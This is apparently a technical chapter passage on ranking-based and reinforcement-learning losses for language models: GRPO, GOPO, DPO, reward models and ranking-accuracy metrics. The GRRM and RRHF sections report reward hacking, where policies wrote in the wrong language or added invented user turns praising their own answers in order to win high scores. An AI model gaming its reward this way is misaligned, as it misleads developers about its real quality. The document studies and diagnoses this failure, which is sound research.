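Most of the losses described so far compare candidates collected before training. Online reinforcement learning samples new candidates from the current policy throughout training and uses a reward to decide how much to raise or lower each one's probability. One widely used version, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares the candidates for a prompt with one another, much as a ranking loss does.

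### Raising the expected quality

Instead of putting candidates in order, a loss can aim to raise their average quality. Edunov and colleagues did this with an expected-risk loss. The cost c of a candidate is 1 minus its quality label (BLEU, in their translation experiments), and the loss is the average cost, weighted by the candidates' relative probabilities:

L = p₁c₁ + … + p_K c_K, where pᵢ = exp(sᵢ)/[exp(s₁) + … + exp(s_K)]

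Here sᵢ is candidate i's per-token score. A gradient step pushes each candidate by its share pᵢ times the difference between its quality and the current average. In the running example, the average quality is 0.48:

| Candidate | Quality | Share | Quality minus average | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.22 | +0.42 | +0.090 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.26 | +0.12 | +0.031 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.20 | +0.02 | +0.003 |
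| D | 0.1 | 0.32 | −0.38 | −0.124 |

The weights add up to zero, as they do in the pairwise losses, so this loss doesn't determine the overall level of the scores either. But it has no target order, because it is lowest when the best candidate has all the relative probability, whatever the order of the rest. It also has little effect on candidates that are unlikely under the model. If A's share were 0.01, A would get almost no upward push, whereas a logistic loss pushes hardest on the pairs that the model misorders most badly.

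On German-to-English translation, the expected-risk loss reached 32.84 BLEU, the highest of the five sequence-level losses that Edunov and colleagues tried. The two margin losses reached 32.55 and 32.59, and cross-entropy with label smoothing reached 32.23. Standard deviations over five runs were about 0.1. All the sequence-level losses included a cross-entropy term. In a separate test with five candidates per sentence, the expected-risk loss raised the score from 32.21 to 32.85 with that term, but only to 32.45 without it.

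### From policy gradients to GRPO

The expected-risk loss averages over a small set of candidates. Reinforcement learning aims to maximize the average reward over everything the policy might write. Nobody can compute that average exactly, but its gradient is also an average over the policy's outputs:

∇(average reward) = average over y drawn from π of r(x, y) ∇log π(y | x)

REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient algorithm, therefore samples an output and uses its reward as the weight on its log-probability. Using a single sample makes the updates noisy. If all rewards are positive, it pushes even D up, though less strongly than A. The updates are still correct on average because the probabilities must add up to 1, but the errors can take many samples to cancel.

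Subtracting a baseline reduces the noise. With a baseline of 0.5, A's weight becomes +0.4 and D's −0.4. The average gradient stays the same for any baseline that doesn't depend on the output, as Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, show in their derivation of GRPO. PPO trains a value model to supply the baseline. GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, uses the average reward of several outputs instead:

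1. Sample a group of G outputs for the same prompt.
2. Give each output a reward, from a reward model or an automatic check.
3. Compute each output's advantage: Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean)/(standard deviation), taken over the group.
4. Use Aᵢ as the weight for every token in output i, divided by the output's length.

With the running example's quality labels as rewards, the mean is 0.525 and the standard deviation is 0.286. The advantages are about 1.31 for A, 0.26 for B, −0.09 for C and −1.49 for D.

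Two further terms limit how far the policy moves. The first compares each token's current probability with its probability when the policy sampled it. The loss stops pushing up a token in a good output once it has become, say, 20% more likely, and stops pushing down a token in a poor output once it has become 20% less likely. This resembles the cutoff in a hinge loss. The second term is a KL penalty.

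*DeepSeekMath* describes a 7-billion-parameter model trained on about 144,000 mathematics questions, with 64 outputs per question. The model reached 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 51.7% on the harder MATH set, and it improved on every benchmark outside its training data. GRPO uses less memory than PPO because it has no value model. According to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers often use far more samples per prompt with GRPO than with earlier methods, because each advantage depends entirely on the rest of the group.

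### What GRPO shares with ranking losses

An output's distance from the group's mean equals its average difference from the group's members, so one can write the advantage as a sum over pairs:

Aᵢ = [(rᵢ − r₁) + … + (rᵢ − r_G)]/(G × standard deviation)

GRPO therefore pushes each pair of outputs apart in proportion to the difference in their rewards. A and D, whose rewards differ by 0.8, count eight times as much as B and C, whose rewards differ by 0.1. When rewards only mark outputs as correct or incorrect, every pair of one correct and one incorrect output counts equally. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) derives this form and concludes that GRPO implicitly contrasts all such pairs.

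With only two outputs, the better one gets +1 and the worse one −1, whether their rewards are 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.51 and 0.50. *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance* (2026) cites earlier work that equates this case with DPO on newly sampled pairs.

The weights still behave differently during training. In DPO, a pair's weight shrinks as the policy raises the likelihood of the preferred output relative to the other. GRPO's advantages depend only on the rewards, so an output can keep its full weight even if it is already far more likely than the others in its group. GRPO relies on fresh sampling to stop reinforcing such an output. As poor outputs become rare, they stop appearing in the groups, and when every output in a group gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero. Mishra and colleagues point out that GRPO therefore learns nothing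 from prompts that the policy always gets right or always gets wrong.

*DeepSeekMath* also tests the value of fresh samples separately from GRPO. It trains a 1.3-billion-parameter model to imitate correct solutions, sampled either from the starting model or from the current version of the model being trained. The two methods did about equally well early on, when the starting and current models were nearly the same, but training on fresh solutions was clearly better later.

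Like losses on whole candidates, GRPO doesn't identify the tokens responsible for a result. A decisive step and an irrelevant opening phrase in the same output get the same advantage. When Mishra and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, the outputs' contributions to the gradient lay mostly along about two directions, whether the group had two, four or eight outputs. The model still learned faster with larger groups, which they attribute to better estimates of those directions.

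### Keeping only the order

Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, replace GRPO's advantage with one that depends only on an output's rank in the group:

Aᵢ = 2 − 4(rank − 1)/(G − 1)

The best output always gets 2, the worst gets −2, and the others are evenly spaced between them:

| Candidate | Reward | GRPO | GOPO | All-pairs logistic loss, equal scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | +1.31 | +2.00 | +1.5 |
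| B | 0.6 | +0.26 | +0.67 | +0.5 |
| C | 0.5 | −0.09 | −0.67 | −0.5 |
| D | 0.1 | −1.49 | −2.00 | −1.5 |

GOPO's weights are exactly 4/3 times those of the all-pairs logistic loss when all the model scores are equal. GOPO can therefore be seen as a ranking loss on fresh samples, with weights that stay fixed instead of shrinking as the model learns to order the pairs correctly.

Choi and colleagues argue that reward models learn from comparisons, so they are good at identifying the better response but not at estimating how much better it is. In principle, the Bradley–Terry loss determines the differences in reward between responses, but only with enough comparisons and preferences that follow the Bradley–Terry model. Choi and colleagues note that these differences are often poorly calibrated in practice, especially on text unlike the training data. The order of the responses can be wrong too,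 though many errors in the differences don't change it.

They compared GOPO with GRPO on Qwen3 models of three sizes, with eight responses to each prompt and rewards from open-weight reward models. GPT-5 then compared the two trained models' outputs. These are GOPO's win rates at the end of training, averaged over three sampling temperatures:

| Model | Summaries of Reddit posts | Chat |
|---|---|---|
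| Qwen3 1.7B | 56% | 52% |
| Qwen3 4B | 51% | 54% |
| Qwen3 8B | 56% | 57% |

GOPO was ahead in every case, but usually only slightly, and the results varied during training. For the 8-billion-parameter model on chat, GRPO did better in 5 of the 24 combinations of checkpoint and temperature. GOPO's gain in speed was larger, as it typically reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half as many steps. Its outputs at that point were about as good as the final GRPO model's.

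GOPO's larger weights may explain part of that speed. Choi and colleagues prove that the random part of its gradient has a mean square 4(G + 1)/(3(G − 1)) times GRPO's. With eight responses (G = 8), this ratio is 1.71, so the typical size is about 31% larger. GOPO also moved away from the reference model faster. Comparing the methods after the same number of steps therefore doesn't separate the benefit of ranks from the benefit of larger updates. A fairer test would scale both sets of weights to the same size.

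### DPO and GRPO in one framework

de Vries, Lawrence and Dai (2026), in *Follow the Winners*, derive both DPO and GRPO from the same starting point. They suppose that someone has compared a batch of outputs, and look for a policy close to the current one that makes the observed result likely. If the result is a full ranking, the batch has two outputs and the scores are log-ratios, the Plackett–Luce model gives DPO.

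If the result names only one winner, chosen with probability proportional to exp(reward), each output gets the weight

rᵢ − log[exp(r₁) + … + exp(r_N)]

Replacing the logarithm with the average reward gives GRPO's advantage before it is divided by the standard deviation. The average is never larger than the logarithm, so this advantage is an upper bound on the original weight. The researchers acknowledge that raising an upper bound doesn't necessarily raise the quantity it bounds, so the link to GRPO is looser than the link to DPO.

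Follow the Winners (FTW) adapts the cross-entropy method, a general optimization technique that repeatedly samples solutions, keeps the best and refits the sampler to them. FTW stores recent outputs in memory, draws small batches from it, and trains with cross-entropy loss on the best few in each batch. It doesn't need several attempts from the same starting point, which can be impossible to arrange for an agent working in a live computer system.

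The framework also predicts when using only the order of rewards will work poorly. Suppose one option always earns a reward of 10, and another averages 0 with a standard deviation of 20. The second option wins 31% of comparisons, and its share approaches 50% as the noise grows. The order doesn't show that its losses are as large as its wins. In a simulated test of this kind, DPO stopped favoring the better option as the noise increased, and FTW did so at a higher noise level. GRPO kept choosing it, though only with a learning rate that shrank as the noise grew. When rewards included rare but extreme values, GRPO became unstable, while DPO and FTW did not.

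On a question-answering task with a search tool, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained with FTW answered 35.5% of questions correctly, compared with published results of 33.6% for GRPO and 32.5% for PPO. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, FTW did about as well as GRPO and PPO when it kept the best one or two of every five attempts. When it kept three, the success rate peaked at about 40% and then collapsed. Attempts at the puzzle essentially succeed or fail, so whenever fewer than three of the five succeeded, the model was trained to imitate failures.

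### When the size of the reward helps

Liu, Qin and colleagues take the opposite view from Choi and colleagues. They object that Plackett–Luce treats labels of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 the same as labels of 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. This objection applies to any method that uses only the order of the labels.

GRPO doesn't distinguish these two lists either. Dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of 1.22, 0 and −1.22 for both. To keep the difference, a developer would have to leave out the division, which gives weights of ±0.49 for the first list and ±0.01 for the second. What GRPO does keep is the relative spacing within a list. Suppose that D's reward in the running example falls from 0.1 to −3:

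| Candidate | Reward | GRPO | GOPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | +0.72 | +2.00 |
| B | 0.6 | +0.53 | +0.67 |
| C | 0.5 | +0.47 | −0.67 |
| D | −3.0 | −1.72 | −2.00 |

If D really is terrible, GRPO correctly treats the other three as similarly good, and GOPO wrongly pushes C down. But if D's low score is a reward model error, that one error makes GRPO lose most of the distinction between A and C, which GOPO preserves.

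The experiments behind the two views used different kinds of reward. *LiPO* used average win probabilities as labels, which lie between 0 and 1, so one odd response could not dominate a list. GOPO's experiments used raw reward-model scores, which are unbounded. A possible compromise is to turn raw scores into average win probabilities before computing GRPO's advantages, which keeps the spacing but limits the effect of outliers. *LiPO* also trained on stored candidates, so its results don't show how much reward sizes help with fresh samples.

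Order alone is clearly unsuitable when an automatic check marks answers right or wrong. If seven of eight answers are correct, GRPO gives each correct answer a weight of 0.38 and the wrong one −2.65. GOPO's formula has to put the seven correct answers in some order, and it gives three of them negative weights. Choi and colleagues designed GOPO for tasks without such checks. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also recommends GRPO for exact rewards, such as whether code passes its tests, and GOPO for learned rewards on subjective qualities, such as style.

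### A reward model that ranks the group

Changing the reward model can also make the ranking more reliable. In *GRRM*, Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that when language models grade translations one at a time, they often give several candidates the same top score despite clear differences in quality. Equal rewards produce zero advantages, so GRPO gets no training signal.

The group relative reward model (GRRM) takes all the candidate translations of a sentence as input together. It generates a written comparison, ranks the candidates and gives them scores that match the ranking. Training started from Qwen2.5-7B and used about 18,800 Chinese–English examples labeled by Gemini 2.5 Pro. It consisted of supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, in which GRRM's own reward was the share of candidate pairs whose order, including ties, it got right.

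They then used several reward models to train translation models with GRPO. The table shows how well the reward models ranked existing translations, and how an AI judge, gpt-oss-120b, scored the resulting models' translations from English into seven languages:

| Reward | Ranking accuracy, all outside tests | Ranking accuracy, difficult phrases | Translation score after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | – | – | 65.7 |
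| Grader of single translations | 48.6% | 38.4% | 8.2 |
| Bradley–Terry reward model | 62.1% | 58.8% | 64.9 |
| BLEURT, which needs a reference translation | – | – | 82.0 |
| GRRM | 64.4% | 73.9% | 83.9 |

Training with the single-translation grader or the Bradley–Terry model led to reward hacking, in which the policy earns high rewards without doing the task. The policies often wrote English instead of the target language. Across all the ranking tests, the Bradley–Terry model was only 2.3 percentage points less accurate than GRRM, but the policy trained with it was far worse. A test on existing translations may contain too few outputs in the wrong language to show whether a reward model would reject them.

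Grading translations together rather than separately also raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's average ranking accuracy from 56.2% to 70.1%, without any new training.

Yang, Cheng and colleagues note that GRRM may give a high score to the best translation in a group even if all the translations are poor. GRPO has the same problem with any reward, since subtracting the group's mean reward removes information about how good the group is overall. GRRM also has to generate its comparison as text, so it takes longer than a reward model that returns only a number.

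### When the policy exploits the ranking

Using only the order of the rewards does not prevent reward hacking. RRHF's ranking term does this, yet when Yuan and colleagues moved from stored responses to fresh ones, training led to the friendly but empty responses described earlier. The policy also learned to add an invented user turn that praised its own answer, and the researchers cut this turn off before scoring.

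Training on a fixed set of candidates limits how much the policy can exploit the reward model's errors, because the only errors it can learn from are those in the ranking of these candidates. With fresh samples, the policy can move toward any kind of text that the reward model overrates, and each round of sampling produces more of it. Ranks and standardized rewards both reinforce such text if the reward model ranks it first.

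The KL penalty limited the damage by changing the ranking. Yuan and colleagues subtracted 0.01 times the log-ratio of policy to reference probability from each reward, so a response lost one point if its log-probability had risen by 100. Training with fresh samples took about 30 hours, compared with 4 to 6 hours for training on stored responses, which took another 4 to 6 hours to generate.

### Current training pipelines

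Open reports from 2025 and 2026 describe both offline ranking and online reinforcement learning, often in the same pipeline. *WildTrace* (2026) lists SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning as the three typical methods. The *Boosting Reinforcement Learning* paper describes a shorter sequence as conventional for reasoning models: SFT, then reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can verify.

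*Olmo 3* documents a pipeline with all three stages, and *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) gives the amounts of data for its 7-billion-parameter models:

| Model | Offline ranking | Online reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Think, which writes out its reasoning first | DPO on about 200,000 pairs | GRPO variant on about 105,000 prompts |
| Instruct, which answers directly | DPO on about 260,000 pairs, including multi-turn conversations | The same stage |
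| RL-Zero, trained straight from the base model | None | GRPO variant, with separate versions for mathematics, code, instruction following and a mixture |

The developers trained the Think models with both DPO and reinforcement learning, using data for each that covered mathematics, coding, instruction following and general conversation. For Instruct, they used DPO particularly to improve multi-turn conversation and keep answers concise. The 32-billion-parameter Think model improved further when they extended the reinforcement learning stage.

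Unlike RRHF's successful online run, the reinforcement learning stage has no KL penalty, probably because its rewards are verifiable, and a check on a mathematical answer is harder to exploit than a learned reward model. Where no such check exists, developers still need learned rewards. For example, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) applies GRPO to open-ended tasks with a reward model trained on human preferences.

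The TeleChat and LLM-jp reports also describe building pairs of preferred and rejected responses, so offline ranking remained in use beyond Olmo. These few open model families don't show how common each combination is among developers who keep their methods private.

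## Checking whether the model learned the ranking

A falling loss doesn't show whether the model now gives better outputs higher probabilities, or whether it writes better ones. A model can improve in one of these ways and not the other, so researchers use several measures:

| Measure | What it compares | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss | The candidates' scores with the loss's own target | The order of the probabilities, and what the model now writes |
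| Ranking accuracy | The policy's probabilities for the two responses in a pair | Everything outside the test pairs |
| Reward accuracy | The log-ratios of policy to reference probability for the two responses | Pairs in which the policy still favors the worse response |
| Rank correlation | The order of the scores with the order of the labels, over a whole list | Whether the mistakes are near the top |
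| Win rate | The model's fresh outputs with an opponent's, according to a judge | The judge's own biases, and how the model would rank other texts |

The usual rank correlation is Spearman's:

ρ = 1 − 6(d₁² + … + d_K²)/(K(K² − 1))

Here dᵢ is the difference between candidate i's rank by model score and its rank by quality. In the running example, total log-probability orders one of the six pairs correctly, so ranking accuracy is 17% and the rank correlation is −0.8. Per-token scores give 33% and −0.4.

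Ranking accuracy and reward accuracy are easy to confuse. In the earlier pair, the preferred response had the higher log-ratio but was still less likely than the other response, so the pair counts as correct for reward accuracy and wrong for ranking accuracy.

*AgenticGen* (2026), which describes a system for making video advertisements, reports accuracy on pairs that record which output did better commercially. Accuracy was 50.18% for the SFT model and 57.41% after DPO, but these figures are not directly comparable because the first uses sequence likelihood and the second uses log-ratios. Scoring both models by likelihood would show how much DPO improved the ranking under the probabilities that the model samples from.

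### A large gain with a weak order

BRIO made a large gain in ROUGE, but the rank correlation between probability and ROUGE on its own candidates was only 0.184, compared with 0.047 for BART. If the models' scores and the candidates' quality both followed bell curves, these correlations would mean that BART ordered about 52% of pairs correctly and BRIO about 56%.

The two models were ranking different texts in that test. Liu and colleagues also had both models rank the same set of PEGASUS summaries, and the correlation rose from 0.121 to 0.277, so training did improve the ordering. A summarizer can improve a great deal without ranking well, because it only has to make good summaries likely enough for beam search to find them and doesn't have to sort them.

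### How chat models order preference data

Chen and colleagues asked whether models trained on preferences rank preferred responses above rejected ones. They took 1,000 examples from each of six datasets and tested open models, including Llama 2 7B Chat and Gemma 7B IT. On most of the datasets, the preference-trained models ordered fewer than 60% of pairs correctly. Two families allow a comparison with the same model before DPO:

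| Model | Anthropic dialogue: total | Anthropic dialogue: per token | AlpacaFarm: total | AlpacaFarm: per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B, SFT | 46.2% | 49.5% | 41.5% | 54.5% |
| Zephyr 7B, DPO | 46.5% | 50.9% | 42.1% | 54.3% |
| Tulu 2 7B, SFT | 46.7% | 51.8% | 41.9% | 53.2% |
| Tulu 2 7B, DPO | 46.1% | 51.4% | 42.1% | 53.4% |

DPO changed none of these figures by more than 1.4 points. The totals are below 50%, probably because preferred responses tend to be longer. Dividing by length mostly corrects for this, but the models still do little better than chance.

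The dataset of synthetic pairs written by GPT-J was an exception, with most models exceeding 90% on per-token scores. Even GPT-2, which had no preference training, reached 81.5%, so those pairs were easy to tell apart. UltraFeedback has four responses to each prompt, and Chen and colleagues counted a ranking as correct only if all four were in the right order. No model exceeded 3.5%, while random ordering would give 4.2%.

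### What perfect training would achieve

Even a policy that perfectly optimizes the training objective might have low accuracy, since DPO and RLHF both keep the policy near a reference model. Chen and colleagues' formula for the ideal policy, given earlier, can be used to check this. For a pair with 60% agreement and β = 0.1, the ideal policy multiplies the reference model's odds in favor of the preferred response by about 58.

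The ideal policy therefore corrects this pair only if the reference model made the rejected response less than 58 times as likely as the preferred one. In log-probability, that is an error of 4.1 nats (a nat is one unit of natural logarithm). The limit depends heavily on agreement and on β:

| Share who prefer the better response | Largest error corrected, β = 0.1 | Largest error corrected, β = 1 |
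|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.1 nats | 0.4 nats |
| 80% | 13.9 nats | 1.4 nats |
| 99.9% | 69.1 nats | 6.9 nats |

Haldar and colleagues derive a similar condition for full rankings. For each pair of neighbors in the ranking that the reference model orders wrongly, β must be at most Δ/b. Here Δ is the gap in ideal reward before scaling by β, and b is the reference model's error in nats. A single pair with a small Δ and a large b can limit β for the whole dataset. For example, if Δ = 0.4 and b = 30, β can't exceed 0.013.

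Chen and colleagues computed the ideal accuracy on AlpacaFarm, where several people had judged each pair. They didn't know every model's β, so they tried five values from 0.01 to 10 and took the median result. The models' actual accuracy was 19 to 59 percentage points below the ideal. Gemma had the smallest gap, with 54% against an ideal of 73% on per-token scores. Llama 2 Chat had the largest, with 40% against 99% on total scores.

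These gaps overstate the failure of the training methods. The ideal figures assume a model that was trained on these pairs and had the true level of agreement for each, but the real models may not have been trained on these pairs at all. A fairer test would use pairs from a model's own training data.

### How low the loss has to go

For a single pair, let d be the preferred response's lead in log-probability under the policy, and let c be the rejected response's lead under the reference model. The DPO loss is then

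L = log(1 + e^(−β(d + c)))

The policy has the pair in the right order when d is at least 0, which is the same as

L ≤ log(1 + e^(−βc))

So the loss at which a pair becomes correct depends on how wrong the reference model was. At β = 0.1:

| Reference model's error (c) | Loss at which the order is right |
|---|---|
| −10 nats (already right) | 1.31 |
| 0 | 0.69 |
| 10 nats | 0.31 |
| 30 nats | 0.049 |
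| 100 nats | 0.00005 |

Every pair starts with a loss of 0.69. Suppose training lowers the loss on two pairs to 0.30. If the reference model gave both responses in the first pair the same log-probability, the preferred response is now 10.5 nats ahead. If it put the preferred response 30 nats behind in the second pair, that response is still 19.5 nats behind. Both pairs contribute equally to the average loss, even though the model ranks only the first correctly.

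Errors of 30 nats are not extreme for total log-probabilities. In one example from Anthropic's data, a user says they will look up reviews of a VPN service. The preferred response is a long paragraph of advice, and the rejected one is "You're welcome." The reference model, a version of Pythia 2.8B, gave the short reply a log-probability 457.6 nats higher than the long one. At β = 0.1, the loss on this pair would have to fall to about 10⁻²⁰ for the trained model to rank the long reply higher. After training, the loss was 3.05, well above its starting value.

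This example also shows a weakness of measuring ranking accuracy on totals. To rank the pair correctly, a model would have to make one exact paragraph more likely than one of the most common replies in English. A very good assistant might never do that, even if it usually gave advice in this situation.

### How often training corrected a pair

Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on Anthropic's dialogue data, using three random seeds for each model. They followed a sample of 1,000 training pairs, grouped by whether the reference model ranked each pair correctly and whether the current policy did.

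In one Pythia run, the policy had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs it initially ranked wrong by the time validation loss was lowest. The loss had fallen mainly because training widened the margin on pairs the policy already ranked correctly. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after the model had begun to overfit. The pairs that stayed wrong were much longer than the easy ones and generally had a less clear winner.

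This is stronger evidence than the gaps on AlpacaFarm because the models were trained on these pairs, but it comes from a single dataset and older models.

### When accuracy and win rate move apart

Chen and colleagues also compared ranking accuracy with win rate. They saved Pythia 2.8B at several points during one pass of DPO, generated 500 responses to training prompts at each point, and had GPT-4 compare them with responses from the reference model.

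Early in training, accuracy and win rate rose together. As the model's weights moved further from their starting point, accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. The loss was still falling on both training and test data, so the usual check for overfitting would not have revealed the problem.

A further experiment varied the reference model's weight in the DPO loss by multiplying c by a constant γ between 0 and 2, where γ = 1 gives ordinary DPO. A smaller γ makes pairs easier to correct. For a pair with an error of 30 nats, the loss must fall to 0.049 at γ = 1, but only to 0.20 at γ = 0.5 and 0.69 at γ = 0. Accuracy and win rate rose and fell together when γ was 1.25 or more, but did not reliably do so at lower values.

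Chen and colleagues suspect that widening the gaps between stored responses eventually damages the writing ability the model acquired in pretraining. Their experiments don't test that explanation directly, but they do show that maximizing ranking accuracy doesn't guarantee better outputs.

### Whether ranking accuracy matters

Chen and colleagues use ranking accuracy to study what the training does. They say they do not recommend it as a measure of quality, and point out that a model could become excellent at classifying preference pairs without writing good text.

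Two of their coauthors, Zhang and Ranganath (2025), later asked in *Preference learning made easy* which measures follow from preference data alone. They set two requirements. First, if a model always gives one response and its opponent always gives another, the model's rating should rise with the chance that people prefer its response. Second, each output should count in proportion to how often the model produces it. They prove that the only measures that satisfy both are win rate and versions of it that first apply an increasing function to each preference probability.

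Ranking accuracy fails the requirement about frequency. In this invented example, the only stored pair prefers A to B:

| Output | Chance of beating the opponent | Probability before training | Probability after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1% | 1% |
| B | 20% | 2% | 0.5% |
| Other good outputs | 60% | 77% | 59% |
| Other poor outputs | 20% | 20% | 39.5% |

Ranking accuracy rises from 0% to 100%, and at β = 0.1 the DPO loss falls from 0.69 to 0.63. But the win rate drops from 51% to 44%, because the model now writes more of the poor outputs that no pair covered. Zhang and Ranganath therefore recommend choosing checkpoints by win rate rather than DPO loss. They also show that with fresh sampling alone, the win rate can still fall as the DPO loss falls.

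Their theorem proves less than it seems to, because its requirement about frequency is nearly the same as its conclusion. The requirement suits a model that answers users with a single sample, but not one that reranks candidates or judges other models' answers, where the ordering is the output. Chen and colleagues warn that poor ranking could also do harm when a model judges its own outputs for further training.

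*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss et al., 2026) makes a related argument about reward models. In a simplified version of reinforcement learning, the strength with which training directly pushes an output up or down is the output's probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. Wrong rewards for outputs that the policy almost never produces therefore have little effect, though ranking accuracy counts them like any other mistake.

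Some ranking mistakes even help training. Suppose the average reward is 0.4, a mediocre output has probability 0.5 and reward 0.6, and the best output has probability 0.01 and reward 1. The pushes toward these outputs are 0.1 and 0.006, so the policy moves toward the mediocre output first and can stay there for a long time. A reward model that wrongly gave the mediocre output a low score would prevent this. Shang and colleagues built versions of ranking accuracy that account for how harmful each mistake is. These usually predicted the results of RLHF better than ordinary ranking accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

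### Whether to work on the misordered pairs

If DPO rarely corrects the pairs that the reference model gets wrong, a developer can either try harder to correct them or stop trying. Two papers from 2025 take opposite approaches, and both report better win rates than DPO.

*FocalPO* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reduces the weight of badly misordered pairs. Its loss is −p^0.05 × log p instead of −log p, where p is the probability of the recorded preference, computed from the implicit rewards. A pair whose implicit reward lead is −5 gets a weight of 0.58, compared with 0.99 in DPO, and at −10 the weight is 0.30. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-controlled win rate rose from 48.2% with DPO to 54.7% for Llama 3 8B Instruct, and from 20.6% to 22.5% for a Mistral 7B model. A version that emphasized the misordered pairs did worse than DPO.

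*AMaPO* describes the opposite approach. It starts from SimPO and requires a larger margin on pairs that are behind the rest of the batch, with no margin on those well ahead. The paper compares the resulting models on UltraFeedback pairs and on RM-Bench, a test of subtle preferences:

| Starting model | Method | UltraFeedback accuracy | RM-Bench accuracy | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
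| Llama 3 8B Base | DPO | 64.7% | 54.6% | 18.2% |
| | SimPO | 78.1% | 56.9% | 22.0% |
| | AMaPO | 77.3% | 58.6% | 26.4% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | DPO | 79.2% | 53.4% | 40.3% |
| | SimPO | 84.5% | 55.7% | 44.7% |
| | AMaPO | 84.0% | 56.5% | 46.1% |

Among models trained from the same starting model, higher RM-Bench accuracy usually goes with a higher win rate. This doesn't hold across different starting models. The base model trained with AMaPO ranks RM-Bench pairs more accurately than any of the Instruct models but has a much lower win rate than they do. There is also an exception on the Mistral 7B base model, where AlphaDPO had the best RM-Bench accuracy (58.4%) but a win rate of only 17.2%, below SimPO's 21.5%.

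The UltraFeedback accuracies are much higher than Chen and colleagues' results, but the two don't conflict, because Chen and colleagues required the right order for four responses and the UltraFeedback accuracies are for pairs. *AMaPO* also treats ordering responses by per-token score as equivalent to ordering them by probability, which is wrong when lengths differ. In the running example, A has a higher per-token score than C but not a higher probability.

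On RM-Bench, the Llama base model trained with DPO ordered 91.6% of pairs correctly when the better response also had the better style, but 15.0% when the better response had the worse style. AMaPO raised the second figure only to 25.4%. A model with average accuracy near 55% can therefore be ranking mostly by style.

Even in *AMaPO*, the evidence for pushing harder on misordered pairs is mixed. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, a version that kept the margin for correctly ordered pairs had a higher win rate than the full method (48.6% against 46.1%), although it did worse on MT-Bench and on the base model. *FocalPO* tests the question more directly by comparing DPO with one version that emphasizes misordered pairs and another that emphasizes correctly ordered ones, but the two versions also change the weights by different amounts. Some misordered pairs are probably mislabeled, which would be a reason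 not to push harder on them.

### Choosing a judge

Win rate is the most relevant measure for a model that generates text, but it depends on the judge. If the judge also supplied the training labels, its mistakes affect both the training data and the test, as in Yuan and colleagues' run with fresh samples.

A developer should therefore use a judge that had no part in labeling, preferably from a different model family, and have people read some of the outputs. In *FocalPO*, GPT-4 labeled the Mistral data and a GPT-4 model also judged the results. A separate reward model labeled the Llama data, and the gain over DPO was larger there, so a shared judge can't explain the whole improvement. Zhang and Ranganath use one model both to label and to evaluate. That suits an experiment in which the judge defines what is good, but it can't show whether people would agree.

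A second metric is little help if it depends on the same reference summary, as ROUGE and BERTScore both do.

Win rates are also noisy. With 500 comparisons and a rate near 50%, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points. Variation between training runs can be much larger. In one of Zhang and Ranganath's reinforcement learning setups, four increasing values of β from 0.001 to 1 gave win rates of 69%, 42%, 49% and 69%, which looks more like unstable training than an effect of β.

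### Diagnosing a training run

| Symptom | Likely cause | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The loss falls but ranking accuracy hardly changes | Training is widening leads that were already right | Split the pairs by the reference model's order and count how many changed |
| Reward accuracy is high and ranking accuracy is low | The reference model's preferences still outweigh what the policy learned | Compute both on the same pairs, and compare c with the policy's gain |
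| Ranking accuracy is below 50% | Preferred responses are longer | Repeat with per-token scores, and on pairs of similar length |
| Accuracy is high on some pairs and far below 50% on others | The model ranks by style | Use pairs in which the better response has the plainer style |
| Ranking accuracy rises and win rate falls | The policy has moved too far from the reference model | Measure win rate at several checkpoints and try an earlier one |
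| Preferred responses become less likely | Likelihood displacement | Sample outputs and see what gained probability |
| A wider beam gives worse text | Probability doesn't follow quality among the model's own outputs | Compute rank correlation on fresh candidates |
| Results improve only by the measure that supplied the labels | The model has learned that measure's faults | Use a judge that did not label the training data, and check a sample by hand |
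| Win rate jumps between similar settings | Unstable training or too few comparisons | Repeat with new random seeds and more prompts |
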